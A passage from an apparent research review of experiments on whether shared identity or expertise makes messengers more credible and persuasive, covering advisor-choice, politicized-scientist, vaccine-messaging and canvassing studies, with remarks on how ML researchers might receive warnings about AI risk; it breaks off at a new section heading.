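In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) gave people direct evidence of competence on a task unrelated to politics, whereas Kahan's readers could not check how competent the scientist was. American participants recruited online judged whether coloured shapes were "blaps". The correct answers were random, so there was no rule to learn. Between shapes, participants agreed or disagreed with political statements, such as that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics.

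After each answer, participants saw the response of one of four advisers. They thought the advisers were earlier participants, but each was an algorithm shown as a picture of an animal. Two advisers agreed with the participant on 80 per cent of the political statements and two on 20 per cent. In each pair, one judged 80 per cent of the shapes correctly and the other 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Participants saw each adviser judge 20 shapes and learned each time whether it was right.

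Participants then judged 120 more shapes, choosing each time which of two advisers to hear from. They expected a bonus based on their performance. The table gives the results of the first experiment (97 people) and a near-repeat (101 people).

| Adviser | Share of all choices (%) | Rated skill with shapes (0–100) | Participant switched answer after disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 33 / 33 | 75 / 72 | 62 / 58 |
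| Like-minded, guessing | 30 / 27 | 69 / 67 | 57 / 45 |
| Opposed, accurate | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 58 / 52 |
| Opposed, guessing | 13 / 18 | 56 / 58 | 42 / 41 |

Political agreement raised an adviser's skill rating by 9 to 13 points, while being right 80 per cent of the time instead of 50 raised it by only 4 to 7. In both experiments, participants rated a like-minded adviser who was right half the time as more skilled than an accurate adviser who disagreed with them politically. They also chose to hear from the like-minded adviser more often, but in the second experiment that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

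When participants saw an adviser's answer, they followed an accurate adviser with opposing politics at least as often as a like-minded one who was guessing. These last figures are less reliable because participants had chosen which advisers to hear. Zhang and Rand (2023) point out in *Sincere or motivated?* that, because of this selection, the figures do not measure the effect of an adviser's politics on influence.

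The design probably exaggerated the influence of politics relative to skill. The political gap between advisers (80 per cent agreement against 20) was twice as wide as the accuracy gap (80 per cent against 50). Marks and colleagues also kept only participants who could identify which advisers were more similar to them, with at most one mistake in 12 questions. That removed 57 of 154 people in the first experiment and 85 of 186 in the second. They set no such test for accuracy, so the remaining participants had all noticed the politics but not necessarily the skill.

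Marks and colleagues conclude that politics affected influence entirely through perceived skill. After they adjusted for the skill ratings, the estimated effect fell from 4.3 points to 0.2 in the first experiment and from 2.8 to −0.1 in the second. The effect of politics on whom people chose to hear from fell by only about 40 per cent. The experiments did not randomise the ratings, so they are good evidence that shared politics raises perceived skill but weaker evidence that perceived skill is why people then listen.

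### Scientists who post about politics

When an audience cannot watch a messenger solve problems, the messenger's public political statements may affect their credibility. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) showed 1,704 Americans profiles of invented scientists and asked them to rate each one's credibility from 0 to 10. The researchers randomly varied the scientists' gender, field, seniority and university, and also varied their politics through a short biography and a real Twitter post.

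On average, people found the politically neutral scientist the most credible, and credibility fell as the posts became more partisan in either direction. A second sample of 2,000 people gave nearly the same results. The table shows the percentage difference in credibility from the neutral scientist.

| Scientist's posts | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly Democratic | −11 | about 0 | −26 |
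| Moderately Democratic | −7 | about 0 | −16 |
| Moderately Republican | −9 | −18 | +3 |
| Strongly Republican | −39 | −60 | −12 |

Democrats found scientists who shared their politics no more credible than the neutral scientist, and Republicans found them only slightly more credible. Scientists who opposed the audience's politics lost much more credibility. But posting about politics may itself make a scientist less credible, because many people think scientists should stay out of it, and that loss would hide any gain from shared politics.

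One way to separate the two is to compare how the same audience rates messengers from both parties. Republicans rated the moderate Republican 3 per cent above neutral and the moderate Democrat 16 per cent below. If the two posts were equally partisan, posting itself lowered the rating by about 6 per cent, and politics raised or lowered it by about 10 per cent. For Democrats, both figures are about 9 per cent. So shared politics may well have helped about as much as opposed politics hurt.

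This calculation works badly for the strong posts. Even Republicans marked down the strong Republican, which loyalty cannot explain, and Democrats marked him down by 60 per cent. Alabrese and colleagues used only one post for each position, and the posts covered different topics, so people may have been reacting to something specific to the strong Republican's post.

Another possibility is that people had already guessed the neutral scientist's politics. If both Democrats and Republicans assume that most scientists lean Democratic, Democrats would learn nothing new from a mildly Democratic post, but Republicans would learn something from a mildly Republican one. That would explain why only Republicans gave a bonus. In that case, participants saw the neutral scientist as belonging to a group, as they did the unknown partner in the experiment with Klee and Kandinsky.

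People also responded to ordinary signs of expertise, rating full professors as more credible than assistant professors and scientists at prestigious universities as more credible than those elsewhere. But a prestigious university lowered the credibility of the strong Republican scientist. People did not rate scientists as more credible when their field matched the topic of their post, so it seems they either did not notice relevant expertise or did not care about it.

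Alabrese and colleagues then separated a scientist's position from the scientist's group, which Kahan's design could not do. Each respondent saw one profile of an economist, so the field of expertise was the same for everyone. Some economists posted about economic theory, and others posted about research on how certain policies harm migrants' health, a finding that suits Democrats. In some of these profiles, the biography also carried a political signal, either "advocate for equality" or "proud patriot".

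Among Democrats, the migration research raised the economist's credibility by 8.6 per cent. The left-leaning biography added 1.7 per cent, and the right-leaning one erased the whole gain. Among Republicans, the same research lowered credibility by 12 per cent. The left-leaning biography lowered it by a further 5 per cent, and the right-leaning one raised it by 5 per cent. Switching the biography therefore changed credibility by about 10 per cent in each party, roughly as much as changing the research did. Both a person's position and their group seem to affect how credible others find them.

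### Trust in motives and trust in competence

These credibility ratings do not distinguish people who thought a scientist ignorant from those who thought the scientist biased. Researchers who study public attitudes to risk have tried to separate these judgments. Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003), in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context*, propose that people trust a source's motives when they think it shares their values, and have confidence in its competence when it has performed well. Trust and confidence both make people more willing to cooperate with the source, for example by taking its advice.

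Much of the evidence linking perceived shared values to trust comes from surveys. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, questioned students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. Students who thought the people and institutions behind a technology shared their values trusted them more, and students with more trust saw greater benefits and smaller risks. But a student who already likes nuclear power may decide for that reason that the people who run it share her values.

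Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, varied advisers' values and performance. They asked 152 students in London to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, mining and taking ecstasy. For each activity, the students received one figure from a government agency and another from a consumer organisation. One adviser's figures were typically within about 5 per cent of the truth and the other's within about 20 per cent. For the first 16 activities, the students learned the true figure after each estimate.

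Students saw a photograph of each organisation's representative and a short text about that person. According to the texts, one representative had given the same answers as the student to five questions about values, such as whether money matters more than most things, and the other had given the opposite answers. The researchers measured how close the students' later estimates were to each adviser's figures, on a scale where 0.5 means equal reliance and higher numbers mean more reliance on the better adviser. The averages were 0.61 when the agency was the better adviser and 0.58 when the consumer organisation was.

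The students relied more on advisers who shared their values, and on advisers of their own sex and age group. None of these effects depended on which adviser was more accurate. Twyman and colleagues conclude that motives and competence affect trust separately, and found no sign that shared values made the students more forgiving of bad advice.

The experiment does not show whether shared values changed perceived competence. The two effects would also have added up without interacting if the students had credited like-minded advisers with a little extra skill, whatever their record. Twyman and colleagues collected ratings of each adviser's accuracy, which would help to settle this, but did not report them. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Marks and colleagues, whose participants credited like-minded advisers with a roughly constant amount of extra skill.

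People may rely more on shared values when they know little about a subject. In the 2003 study of electromagnetic fields, past performance was only weakly linked to confidence, while trust in motives affected confidence directly. Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher suggested that respondents knew too little about the topic to judge performance and used shared values instead. Earle and Siegrist later found a stronger link between performance and confidence for a familiar risk, but did not fully reproduce the earlier pattern for an unfamiliar one. If the 2003 explanation is right, the public will judge the competence of people who warn about AI largely by whether those people seem to share its values.

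### Good reasons or group loyalty

A listener who thinks that people on her side know more may be reasoning well from limited evidence. *Psychology of advisor choice* argues that when nobody reveals the right answers, agreement is a clue to accuracy, because accurate people agree with one another more often than inaccurate people do. If a listener is right 70 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers, she will agree on 62 per cent of questions (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) with an independent adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time, and on 50 per cent with one who guesses.

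A listener's agreement with an adviser is good evidence of the adviser's expertise only if the listener knows the subject. If she is guessing, she will agree with every independent adviser half the time, however good the adviser is. Someone who overestimates her own knowledge of AI risk will therefore put too much weight on agreement when she judges who else understands it.

Alabrese and colleagues cite a related argument by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro that a source who contradicts an audience loses more credibility when nobody can check the claim later. By that argument, warning of a future catastrophe is especially likely to damage the speaker's reputation.

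Under the other interpretation, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, people rate opponents as less credible because agreeing with them is unpleasant. Both interpretations predict that Kahan's readers would reject scientists who contradicted them, so his main result cannot distinguish the two. They lead to different predictions about how people will respond to better evidence or a stronger reason to be accurate.

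A rational listener should also count a surprising claim only once. In the worked example of the Bayesian model, the engineer's warning raised the listener's belief to 0.37 and also made her trust him less. If she had lowered her trust first and then used that lower trust to weigh the same warning, her belief would have reached only 0.28. It can be reasonable to trust a scientist less when he disagrees with you, but it is not reasonable to then ignore what he said because you trust him less.

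The results of the experiment with shapes are hard to explain by good reasoning alone. Participants saw the accurate opponent get about 16 of 20 shapes right and the like-minded guesser about 10. If one adviser is right 80 per cent of the time and the other 50, an exact tally of those records would favour the opponent as the better adviser by about 4,000 to 1 (4⁶). Only an extreme prior belief in the skill of like-minded people could outweigh that evidence. But participants had to follow four advisers while answering 160 questions, and few can have kept an exact tally. If they remembered the records poorly, a modest prior belief could outweigh the evidence, even without any wish to favour their own side.

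Marks and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people judged financial assets alongside someone else. Participants gave the other person considerable credit for correct judgements they had agreed with, but hardly any for correct judgements they had disagreed with. This looks like bias, because agreement should matter much less once the right answer is known. But asset prices depend partly on luck, so people who trust their own analysis can reasonably attribute the other person's success to chance when the two disagreed.

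Zhang and Rand ran the most direct test. They asked 3,206 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to rate the accuracy of ten non-political headlines, such as a cardiologist's warning against the keto diet. Participants then saw a rating attributed to someone who had voted for either Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and could change their own. The rating they saw always equalled the average verdict of professional fact-checkers, so the advice was equally good whichever voter it came from. Participants could not choose whom to hear from.

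Democrats moved less towards the advice when it came from a Trump voter. Republicans showed no such bias. Zhang and Rand also randomly set the maximum bonus for an accurate final answer at either one cent or ten dollars. They expected the larger bonus to reduce the bias, since people who merely disliked agreeing with opponents would lose more money by rejecting good advice, but it made no significant difference.

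When asked which party's voters had done better at judging headlines, Democrats tended to name their own, even when an accurate answer could earn them ten dollars. Republicans had done slightly better in the pilot group in question. Some participants then learned that the other party's voters had won 17 of 20 comparisons, and substantially raised their opinion of those voters. These Democrats seem to have been sincerely mistaken, and shared identity influenced them by changing how competent they thought the voters were.

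A sincere belief may still be unfounded, because group feeling may have produced it long before the experiment. Zhang and Rand collected their data in January and February 2021, just after Trump's supporters had attacked the US Capitol over false claims of election fraud. Democrats may have had the attack in mind when they judged how well Trump voters assess news. They might be slower to doubt a Republican's view on a less political subject, such as a bridge.

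Democrats found the "proud patriot" economist less credible than an economist who posted the same research with no political signal. This is harder to explain as rational, because someone who reports a finding that is awkward for his own side should seem less biased, as speakers did in Young and de‐Wit's studies when they argued against their own party. Democrats may have disliked him, or taken his biography as a sign of generally poor judgement.

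If people hold these beliefs sincerely, a messenger from outside the group can change them by showing a record of being right, as the feedback in Zhang and Rand's experiment did. The nuclear engineer might do this with past forecasts about AI systems that the audience can check, but no one has such a record on extinction.

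## Survey experiments on health and political messages

In most studies of who gets counted as an expert, people only rated how credible or skilled a messenger seemed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, several teams had participants hear someone recommend a vaccine and then asked how likely they were to get it. Other teams did much the same with political questions such as immigration.

Participants already had opinions on these issues, often strong ones. Researchers had less control than in the laboratory, and few tested all four combinations of shared identity and expertise, with each present or absent. The meaning of a result therefore depends on which messengers they compared.

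### A white coat and a plain shirt

Alsan and Eichmeyer (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand*, recruited 2,893 Black and White American men aged 25 to 51 who had no college education and had not yet had that season's flu vaccine. Each man watched a video recommending the vaccine. Ten actors, five Black and five White, recorded the videos. An actor wore a white coat and stethoscope to play a doctor, and a plain white short-sleeved shirt to play a layperson. The 40-second script was the same except that the layperson said "can't" where the doctor said "cannot".

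Each Black participant saw one of four messengers, with about 400 men in each group. One was a White doctor who first acknowledged that the medical community might have broken the viewer's trust in the past. The table gives the men's average answers, with ratings in standard deviations. The last two columns show how likely the men said they were to get each vaccine, from 0 to 100.

| Messenger | Rating of the messenger | Flu vaccine | COVID-19 vaccine |
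|---|---|---|---|
| Black layperson | −0.25 | 39 | 52 |
| Black doctor | 0.27 | 37 | 43 |
| White doctor who acknowledged past wrongs | 0.18 | 37 | 45 |
| White doctor | 0.08 | 34 | 40 |

The rating combined how qualified the messenger seemed, how much the men trusted his medical advice, and whether they wanted more of it. After adjustment for season and recruitment platform, the Black layperson scored 0.54 standard deviations below the Black doctor. Yet men who heard the layperson put their chance of getting a COVID-19 vaccine 8.8 points higher and remembered slightly more of what he had said.

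The layperson's 8.8-point advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, since its p-value of 0.003 would be only 0.024 after multiplying by the study's eight main outcomes. But the video was about flu, and for flu the advantage was only 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. Alsan and Eichmeyer asked about COVID-19 only in the second of their two flu seasons, so the COVID-19 result comes from 592 men.

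At least two weeks later, the researchers asked the men whether anyone in their household had since had a flu vaccine. Those who had heard the layperson said yes 15 percentage points more often, about 53 per cent against 38. Many men did not answer this second survey. Similar shares dropped out of each group, but the kinds of men who did so may have differed between groups.

Suppose each group had 400 men, half of whom returned, and the messenger made no difference, so 184 households in each group had a vaccination. For dropout alone to produce the reported gap, 58 per cent of the men from vaccinated households would have had to return in the layperson's group and only 42 per cent in the doctor's. That is a large imbalance, so dropout probably does not explain the whole gap, though it could have widened it.

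The figures also rely on the men's own reports. Pharmacies recorded less than 1 per cent of the study's free flu-shot coupons as used, but 15.5 per cent of men said they had used one. Alsan and Eichmeyer think pharmacists often billed insurers instead. Their conclusions did not change when they counted every man whose report conflicted with the records as unvaccinated.

The shirt changed more than the messenger's perceived expertise. In a separate survey, Black raters judged the same actors to be less educated, younger and less attractive in a shirt than in a white coat. A man without a college education may well see a less educated speaker as more like himself. If so, the shirt lowered perceived expertise but raised shared identity, and the experiment tested one against the other. Shared identity may have outweighed expertise, but so may something else that came with the shirt. Alsan and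 Eichmeyer suggest that doctors make some people too anxious to take in information, and that some viewers see them as agents of insurers or drug companies.

The design also lacks a condition in which Black participants saw a White layperson. Presenting the Black speaker as a layperson instead of a doctor raised COVID-19 intentions by about 9 points. If intentions had also risen from 40 with the White doctor to 49 with a White layperson, the layperson's shirt would be persuasive whatever the speaker's race, and distrust of doctors or shared social class would be the more likely explanation. If intentions had stayed at 40, laypeople would persuade these men only when they also shared their race.

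White participants saw only doctors, either White or Black, and the doctor's race had no reliable effect on them. This is surprising because White raters in the separate survey thought the Black actors in white coats were much less educated than the White ones, by 2.84 standard deviations. The doctor's race therefore changed perceived expertise as well as shared identity, so the experiment lacked information equivalence, and both differences should have favoured the White doctor. However, White men assigned a Black doctor were somewhat more likely to abandon the survey, by 2.3 percentage points, which may have removed some of those who minded the doctor's race.

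### Matching race and leaving expertise alone

The coat experiment separates shared identity from expertise more cleanly for Black participants, because Black raters in the separate survey saw no reliable difference in education between the Black and White doctors. Black men in the experiment rated the Black doctor 0.18 standard deviations higher than the White doctor. Their vaccination intentions were also 3 to 4 points higher with the Black doctor, but those differences could be due to chance.

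Pepinsky, Gadarian and colleagues, in *Information From Same-Race/Ethnicity Experts Online Does Not Increase Vaccine Interest*, tested the same thing on a larger and more varied sample. In spring 2021 they surveyed 2,117 unvaccinated Americans, of whom 471 were Black, 430 Hispanic, 319 Asian American and 897 white. About a third saw no message. The others read a short message encouraging COVID-19 vaccination, with the photographs, names and titles of two real medical or public health professionals. For half of these readers the experts shared their race or ethnicity, and for the other half they did not. Every message came from experts, so the study covers only the two expert cells of the table.

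Matching had no measurable effect on anyone's willingness to get vaccinated, encourage others to do so, look for more information or share it. Pepinsky and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which give the largest effect plausibly consistent with the data. For nonwhite participants, the estimated effect on their own vaccination intentions was −0.003 on the survey's scale, with a standard error of 0.054. The upper limit is −0.003 + 1.645 × 0.054, or about 0.09, which is 0.06 standard deviations. The limits were higher for other outcomes, up to 0.17 standard deviations for sharing information.

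These limits are tight, but people who read the message were no more willing to get vaccinated than people who read nothing. Even the right messenger can add little to a message that has no effect, so the experiment shows only that a matched expert could not make this one work.

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, avoided this problem by choosing conversations that did change minds. They pooled eight American experiments with 6,139 observations. In six, canvassers went door to door to discuss transgender rights, immigration or abortion. In the other two, Democrats and Republicans talked to each other on video calls. People were paired at random or nearly so, and nobody spoke as an expert. These experiments fill the two cells that Pepinsky and colleagues left empty.

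The doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.10 standard deviations on average. When the canvasser and the voter were of the same race, the shift was only 0.007 larger, and the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval was about 0.06. Sharing a gender or being within 15 years of each other in age did not help either. The video calls reduced hostility between the parties by 0.33 standard deviations, and similarity again had no reliable extra effect. Before reporting these results, Broockman and colleagues surveyed a small group of academics and campaigners, 80 per cent of whom expected matching race to make canvassing more effective.

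In the studies that logged unsuccessful visits, Broockman and colleagues found no sign that voters open the door more readily to canvassers who look like them, which would distort the comparison. The evidence is weaker for some groups. Among voters of colour alone, the estimated effect of a canvasser of the same race was −0.013 with a standard error of 0.087, so the true effect could be as large as 0.16, which is more than the average effect of the conversations themselves.

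Broockman and colleagues explain the result with dual-process theories of persuasion, in which people judge a message by its arguments when they think hard about it and otherwise rely on cues such as the speaker's appearance. A conversation requires people to listen and reply, so it should make them think. This explanation fits their data, but they had no experiment in which similarity to the speaker did help, so they could not check whether it helps less when people think harder. The theories also do not explain why Pepinsky's participants, who had only glanced at a message online, ignored the cue too.

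### Messengers who point out what they share

In the studies of race, the messenger usually did not draw attention to what they had in common with the audience. Other researchers had the messenger do so and got different results.

In *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts*, Chu, Pink and Willer (2021) recruited 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians who were at least moderately religious. All of them read a biography of Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, watched him answer questions about COVID-19 vaccines, and read an essay on doctors' support for vaccination. For a randomly chosen half, the biography added that Collins was a Christian, he began the video by declaring his trust in Jesus, and the essay said many medical experts are religious.

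Both groups saw the same expert with the same credentials, so the comparison comes close to estimating a controlled direct effect of shared identity. Neither version described Collins as a non-Christian, so the experiment did not compare an insider with an outsider. On 100-point scales, the religious version raised trust in him by 8.4 points and the belief that he shared the participant's values by 14.2 points. It raised vaccination intentions by 1.45 points, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 2.73. The effects were larger among more religious participants.

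Chu and colleagues attribute the change in intentions to shared values, but their mediation analysis estimates an indirect effect through shared values of 3.37 points, more than twice the total effect. Taken literally, the religious cue would also have lowered intentions by about 1.9 points in some other way, perhaps because some Christians disliked hearing a government scientist talk about Jesus. It seems more likely that earlier trust in medicine distorted the estimate, as prior worry about AI can distort a regression on credibility ratings.

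In *How Elite Co-Identity Reinforcement Facilitates Persuasion* (2022), Reny and Gest had voice actors perform messages about immigration from prominent figures. The messages shifted Americans' attitudes only when the speaker also stressed an identity shared with the listener. The experiment did not vary the speakers' expertise, so it does not show how the effect of stressing a shared identity compares with the effect of using a better-informed speaker.

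*The messenger matters in monetary policy communication* (Wabitsch, 2026) comes closer to a full design. A few hundred people in Germany, Spain, France and Italy estimated inflation at various past dates. Before each estimate, they saw a forecast from a different messenger, and the content of the forecast did not depend on who gave it. They learned the messenger's nationality, that the messenger worked for an institution such as the European Central Bank (ECB), or both.

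People moved further towards a forecast from someone of their own nationality, even when they knew that the messenger worked for the ECB. Forecasts from ECB messengers of another nationality had about as much influence as those from ECB messengers whose nationality participants did not know. The difference therefore came from compatriots gaining influence rather than foreigners losing it, as it did with the admirers of Klee and Kandinsky.

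Participants also trusted compatriots more and thought them more capable. The ECB label gave the messengers equal formal standing, but the remaining difference in perceived ability may account for part of the compatriots' advantage. Stating a messenger's job controls for perceived expertise less well than stating their record, because people can still suppose that their own country sends better economists.

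Wabitsch found a similar pattern on Twitter after 48 of the ECB's press conferences. The economic mood of Italians' posts responded more strongly when Mario Draghi, an Italian, was the bank's president, and the mood of French people's posts responded more strongly when Christine Lagarde, who is French, held the job. The difference was about the same for people who often posted about the ECB as for those who rarely did, so expertise may not protect an audience from this effect. However, Draghi and Lagarde differ in more than nationality, and newspapers also covered the bank more when a compatriot ran it.

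### Politicians and doctors

Some experiments have compared a political ally of the audience with a medical expert. Republicans in one focus group said that facts from a doctor would persuade them to get vaccinated but Donald Trump would not. Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, then tested this on 387 Trump voters who were not yet fully vaccinated. One group saw Trump endorse the vaccine in a Fox News interview. Another heard Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), list five facts about it. A third group saw no message.

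In the Trump group, 24 per cent said they would not get fully vaccinated, against 34 per cent in the Frieden group and 35 per cent in the group that saw no video. The difference between the Trump and no-video groups was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the p-value rose to 0.059 when the researchers left out people who had already had one dose. The 10-point gap between the Trump and Frieden groups is no more certain. With groups of about 143 and 116 people, its plausible range is about −1 to 21 points.

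Even a reliable gap would not have shown that shared identity beats expertise. Trump recommended the vaccine and took credit for it, while Frieden gave facts about infection and deaths. The messages therefore differed in argument and setting as well as speaker, as Robertson and colleagues acknowledge. For Trump voters, the experiment compared an insider without expertise to an outside expert. It included neither an outsider without expertise nor an insider with it, and adding the latter, such as a Republican doctor, would have been informative.

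Another trial, *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, sampled unvaccinated Americans in April 2021. It found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially good at persuading conservatives, and slight evidence that Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease expert, was especially bad at it.

Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) report ten experiments with 85,191 American respondents in *Endorsements vs. information*. In October 2020 they asked nearly 15,000 people whether they would take a hypothetical vaccine, and randomly varied who had endorsed it. Trump's name lowered the share who said yes by 9 percentage points on average. Democrats became less willing to take the vaccine, while strong Republicans became somewhat more willing. Fauci's name raised the share by 5.5 points, with little difference between the parties, and naming both men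 roughly cancelled Trump's negative effect.

These people learned only a name, so the experiment avoids the different speeches that Robertson and colleagues had to use. But the name may have changed what people believed about the vaccine as well as the speaker. The question described a fast-track approval process a few weeks before a presidential election, and some Democrats may have taken Trump's endorsement as a sign that officials had rushed the vaccine for political reasons.

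In spring 2021, Baxter-King and colleagues repeated the test with 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated. Endorsements by Joe Biden and Barack Obama now lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 10 and 11 points, apparently among Democrats as well. Fauci's endorsement had a slightly negative effect that could have been due to chance. Shared party membership did not help, possibly because Democrats who were still unvaccinated felt little attachment to their party.

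Expert guidance with no politician attached did better in the same project. In June 2021, telling people which of three mask policies the CDC recommended raised support for that policy by 6 points, equally in both parties. By September the CDC had changed its advice, and telling people about the change raised support for the new policy by only 1.5 points. Respondents of both parties can apparently give an expert body some weight, at least on questions within its remit.

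To show how much a politician's name adds to a message, an experiment must test the words separately. In *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, participants heard speeches for and against immigration by both Obama and Trump, or an actor's recordings of the same speeches. The leaders influenced beliefs beyond the content of their speeches only when they gave an unexpected message to members of their own party. Each man had access to the same sort of information whichever side he argued, so this looks more like the effect of a credible admission than of loyalty alone.

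In a smaller Italian experiment, described in Eurac Research's *Same words, different voice*, 521 people read statements about immigration with or without the names of the right-wing politicians who made them. The names reduced agreement among left-leaning readers and raised it slightly among right-leaning ones. Opposition to the messenger had a larger effect than affinity, as in Bonomi's experiments.

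### Likeness and felt identity

The table shows which messengers the main studies used. "None" means that no participant of the kind described could see such a messenger.

| Study | Insider, expert | Outsider, expert | Insider, not an expert | Outsider, not an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsan and Eichmeyer (Black men) | Black doctor | White doctor | Black layperson | None |
| Pepinsky and colleagues | Expert of same race | Expert of another race | None | None |
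| Broockman and colleagues | None | None | Speaker of same race, age or gender | Speaker who differs |
| Chu and colleagues | Collins, faith mentioned | Collins, faith not mentioned | None | None |
| Robertson and colleagues | None | Frieden | Trump | None |
| Baxter-King and colleagues (Republicans, 2021) | None | Fauci | Trump | Biden or Obama |
| Wabitsch | ECB messenger, same nationality | ECB messenger, other nationality | Same nationality, employer not stated | Other nationality, employer not stated |

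Only Wabitsch has an entry in every column. A messenger with no stated employer has unknown expertise, not low expertise.

The studies that found no benefit from shared identity matched people on race, age or gender. Those that found a benefit mostly used identities that the messenger declared or that were relevant to the issue. Turner's theory would predict this if the demographic traits did not make people feel like members of one group. For example, a voter who discusses abortion with a canvasser her own age may never think of the two of them as a group, while a devout Christian who hears a scientist say he is also Christian probably will.

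Broockman and colleagues note as a limitation that the topic often had nothing to do with the trait the two people shared. They also did not test shared ideology. The Black layperson in the coat experiment, by contrast, shared both race and apparent social class with his audience, and the topic was medicine, where Black Americans have reason to remember mistreatment. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because Pepinsky's readers saw experts explicitly labelled as Black, Latino or Asian American, on the same topic, and did not respond.

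Whether people meet a messenger in person or on video may matter too. In an earlier experiment in Oakland, which Alsan also helped to run, Black men met Black or non-Black doctors in person, and those who met Black doctors took up more preventive care. Results for videos are mixed. Alsan and Eichmeyer describe two trials, run by largely the same team, of recorded messages by real doctors about masks and distancing. In the first, Black viewers looked for slightly more information after hearing a Black doctor. The second, which had a more complicated design, did not show this effect.

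A shared profession may or may not work as a shared identity. ML researchers who see themselves as members of a profession, and feel that a warning is about that profession, are more like the Christians than like the voters canvassed at home.

### Rating a messenger and being persuaded

Alsan and Eichmeyer's participants gave their lowest ratings to the messenger who persuaded them most. Chu's participants rated Collins much higher when he was presented as a Christian, but their intentions changed only about a sixth as much as their trust. A researcher who measured only trust would have seriously misjudged the effect on intentions in both experiments, and would have chosen the wrong messenger in Alsan and Eichmeyer's.

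Reviews of wider literatures also find more consistent evidence on trust than on persuasion or health outcomes. *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing* (2026), a review of health information on social media, covers experiments in which doctors seemed more trustworthy than ordinary users, but the evidence that they persuade more is mixed. Thai readers of a discussion board about HIV were no more persuaded by a doctor than by an ordinary user, while in another experiment doctors on Twitter changed beliefs more. *Exploring the role of racial/ethnic patient–physician concordance in optimizing health* (2026) found that Black patients often report better communication and more trust when their doctor is Black. The evidence on measured health outcomes is less consistent, and much of it is observational.

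The gap may exist partly because the rating measured the wrong kind of competence. Alsan and Eichmeyer asked whether the messenger was qualified to give general medical advice. A man can think a doctor is qualified to treat a broken leg and still doubt what doctors tell him about vaccines. The men's ratings of how useful the message was predicted their vaccination intentions much better than their ratings of the messenger did.

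Another reason comes from *q* in the Bayesian model, the chance that an unreliable speaker would recommend the vaccine anyway. Doctors are supposed to recommend vaccines, so a sceptical listener might set *q* at 0.9 for a doctor and 0.4 for a layperson in a plain shirt. Suppose he thinks the doctor is informed with probability 0.9 and honest with probability 0.6, and that these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8 for the layperson. Multiplying them makes the doctor more reliable, at 0.54 against 0.40. But if the listener starts with a probability of 0.4 that the vaccine is worth having, the doctor's recommendation raises it to 0.61 and the layperson's to 0.64.

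These inputs are invented, and a listener with a lower *q* for doctors would reach the opposite result. But the example shows that someone can rationally consider one messenger more qualified and more reliable, and still learn more from the other. A survey with only the question "How credible is this person?" doesn't measure what the listener expected the person to say.

Credibility ratings and persuasion sometimes agree. In *Political vs. expert* (2026), participants imagined a pandemic caused by an invented virus and read messages from either a political or an expert influencer. The political influencer raised willingness to get vaccinated more than the expert did, and participants also found the political influencer more credible. The researchers paired each type of influencer with different message wordings, but not with audiences of different identities, so the result does not show whether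 the political influencer was more persuasive because of a shared identity with participants.

Asking people to predict what will persuade them or others may be no more reliable than asking for ratings. The Republicans in the focus group expected to ignore Trump, and most of the academics and campaigners whom Broockman and colleagues surveyed expected that matching race would help.

### Audiences that have already refused

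The results of the coat experiment differed by Black men's flu vaccination history. Among the roughly one quarter of participants who had never had a flu vaccine, hearing the layperson instead of the doctor raised intentions to get the flu vaccine by 47 per cent and the COVID-19 vaccine by 49 per cent. The Black doctor's advantage over the White doctor appeared among men who had had a flu vaccine within the past two years. The White doctor's acknowledgement of past wrongs also had its largest effect on intentions in this group.

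Laypeople may look more persuasive than experts because the people being studied are those whom experts have already failed to persuade. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people would get vaccinated on a doctor's advice and 30 on a neighbour's, and that the two tendencies are unrelated. After doctors have spoken to everyone, 50 people remain unvaccinated. None of them will listen to a doctor, but 15 would listen to a neighbour. In an experiment on those 50, the neighbour would persuade 30 per cent and the doctor nobody, although the doctor was the better messenger for the population as a whole.

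Something like this may explain why Fauci's endorsement helped in October 2020, before vaccines were available, but not the following spring among people who were still unvaccinated. Baxter-King and colleagues warn that the two samples differ for this reason, and that the politics had also changed because Trump had turned on Fauci in the meantime. The same caution applies to *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent* (2026), which found that authorities' endorsements reduced vaccination intentions in Kazakhstan after the pandemic, although an earlier study there had found that they helped.

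ML researchers who still dismiss warnings about AI have mostly heard them from other ML researchers. A test on these sceptics could find that a nuclear engineer persuades them better than a colleague does, even if colleagues are why so many others in the field already worry.

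## Field experiments with behaviour as the outcome

Most participants in the vaccine experiments only had to say how likely they were to get vaccinated. In a field experiment, people buy something, change how they farm or let a doctor take their blood, so following a messenger's advice takes money, work or discomfort. Some messengers also deal with the same people for months, as colleagues do. But researchers cannot script months of conversation, and messengers may differ in how hard they try as well as in who they are.

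### Selling paint and tape cleaner

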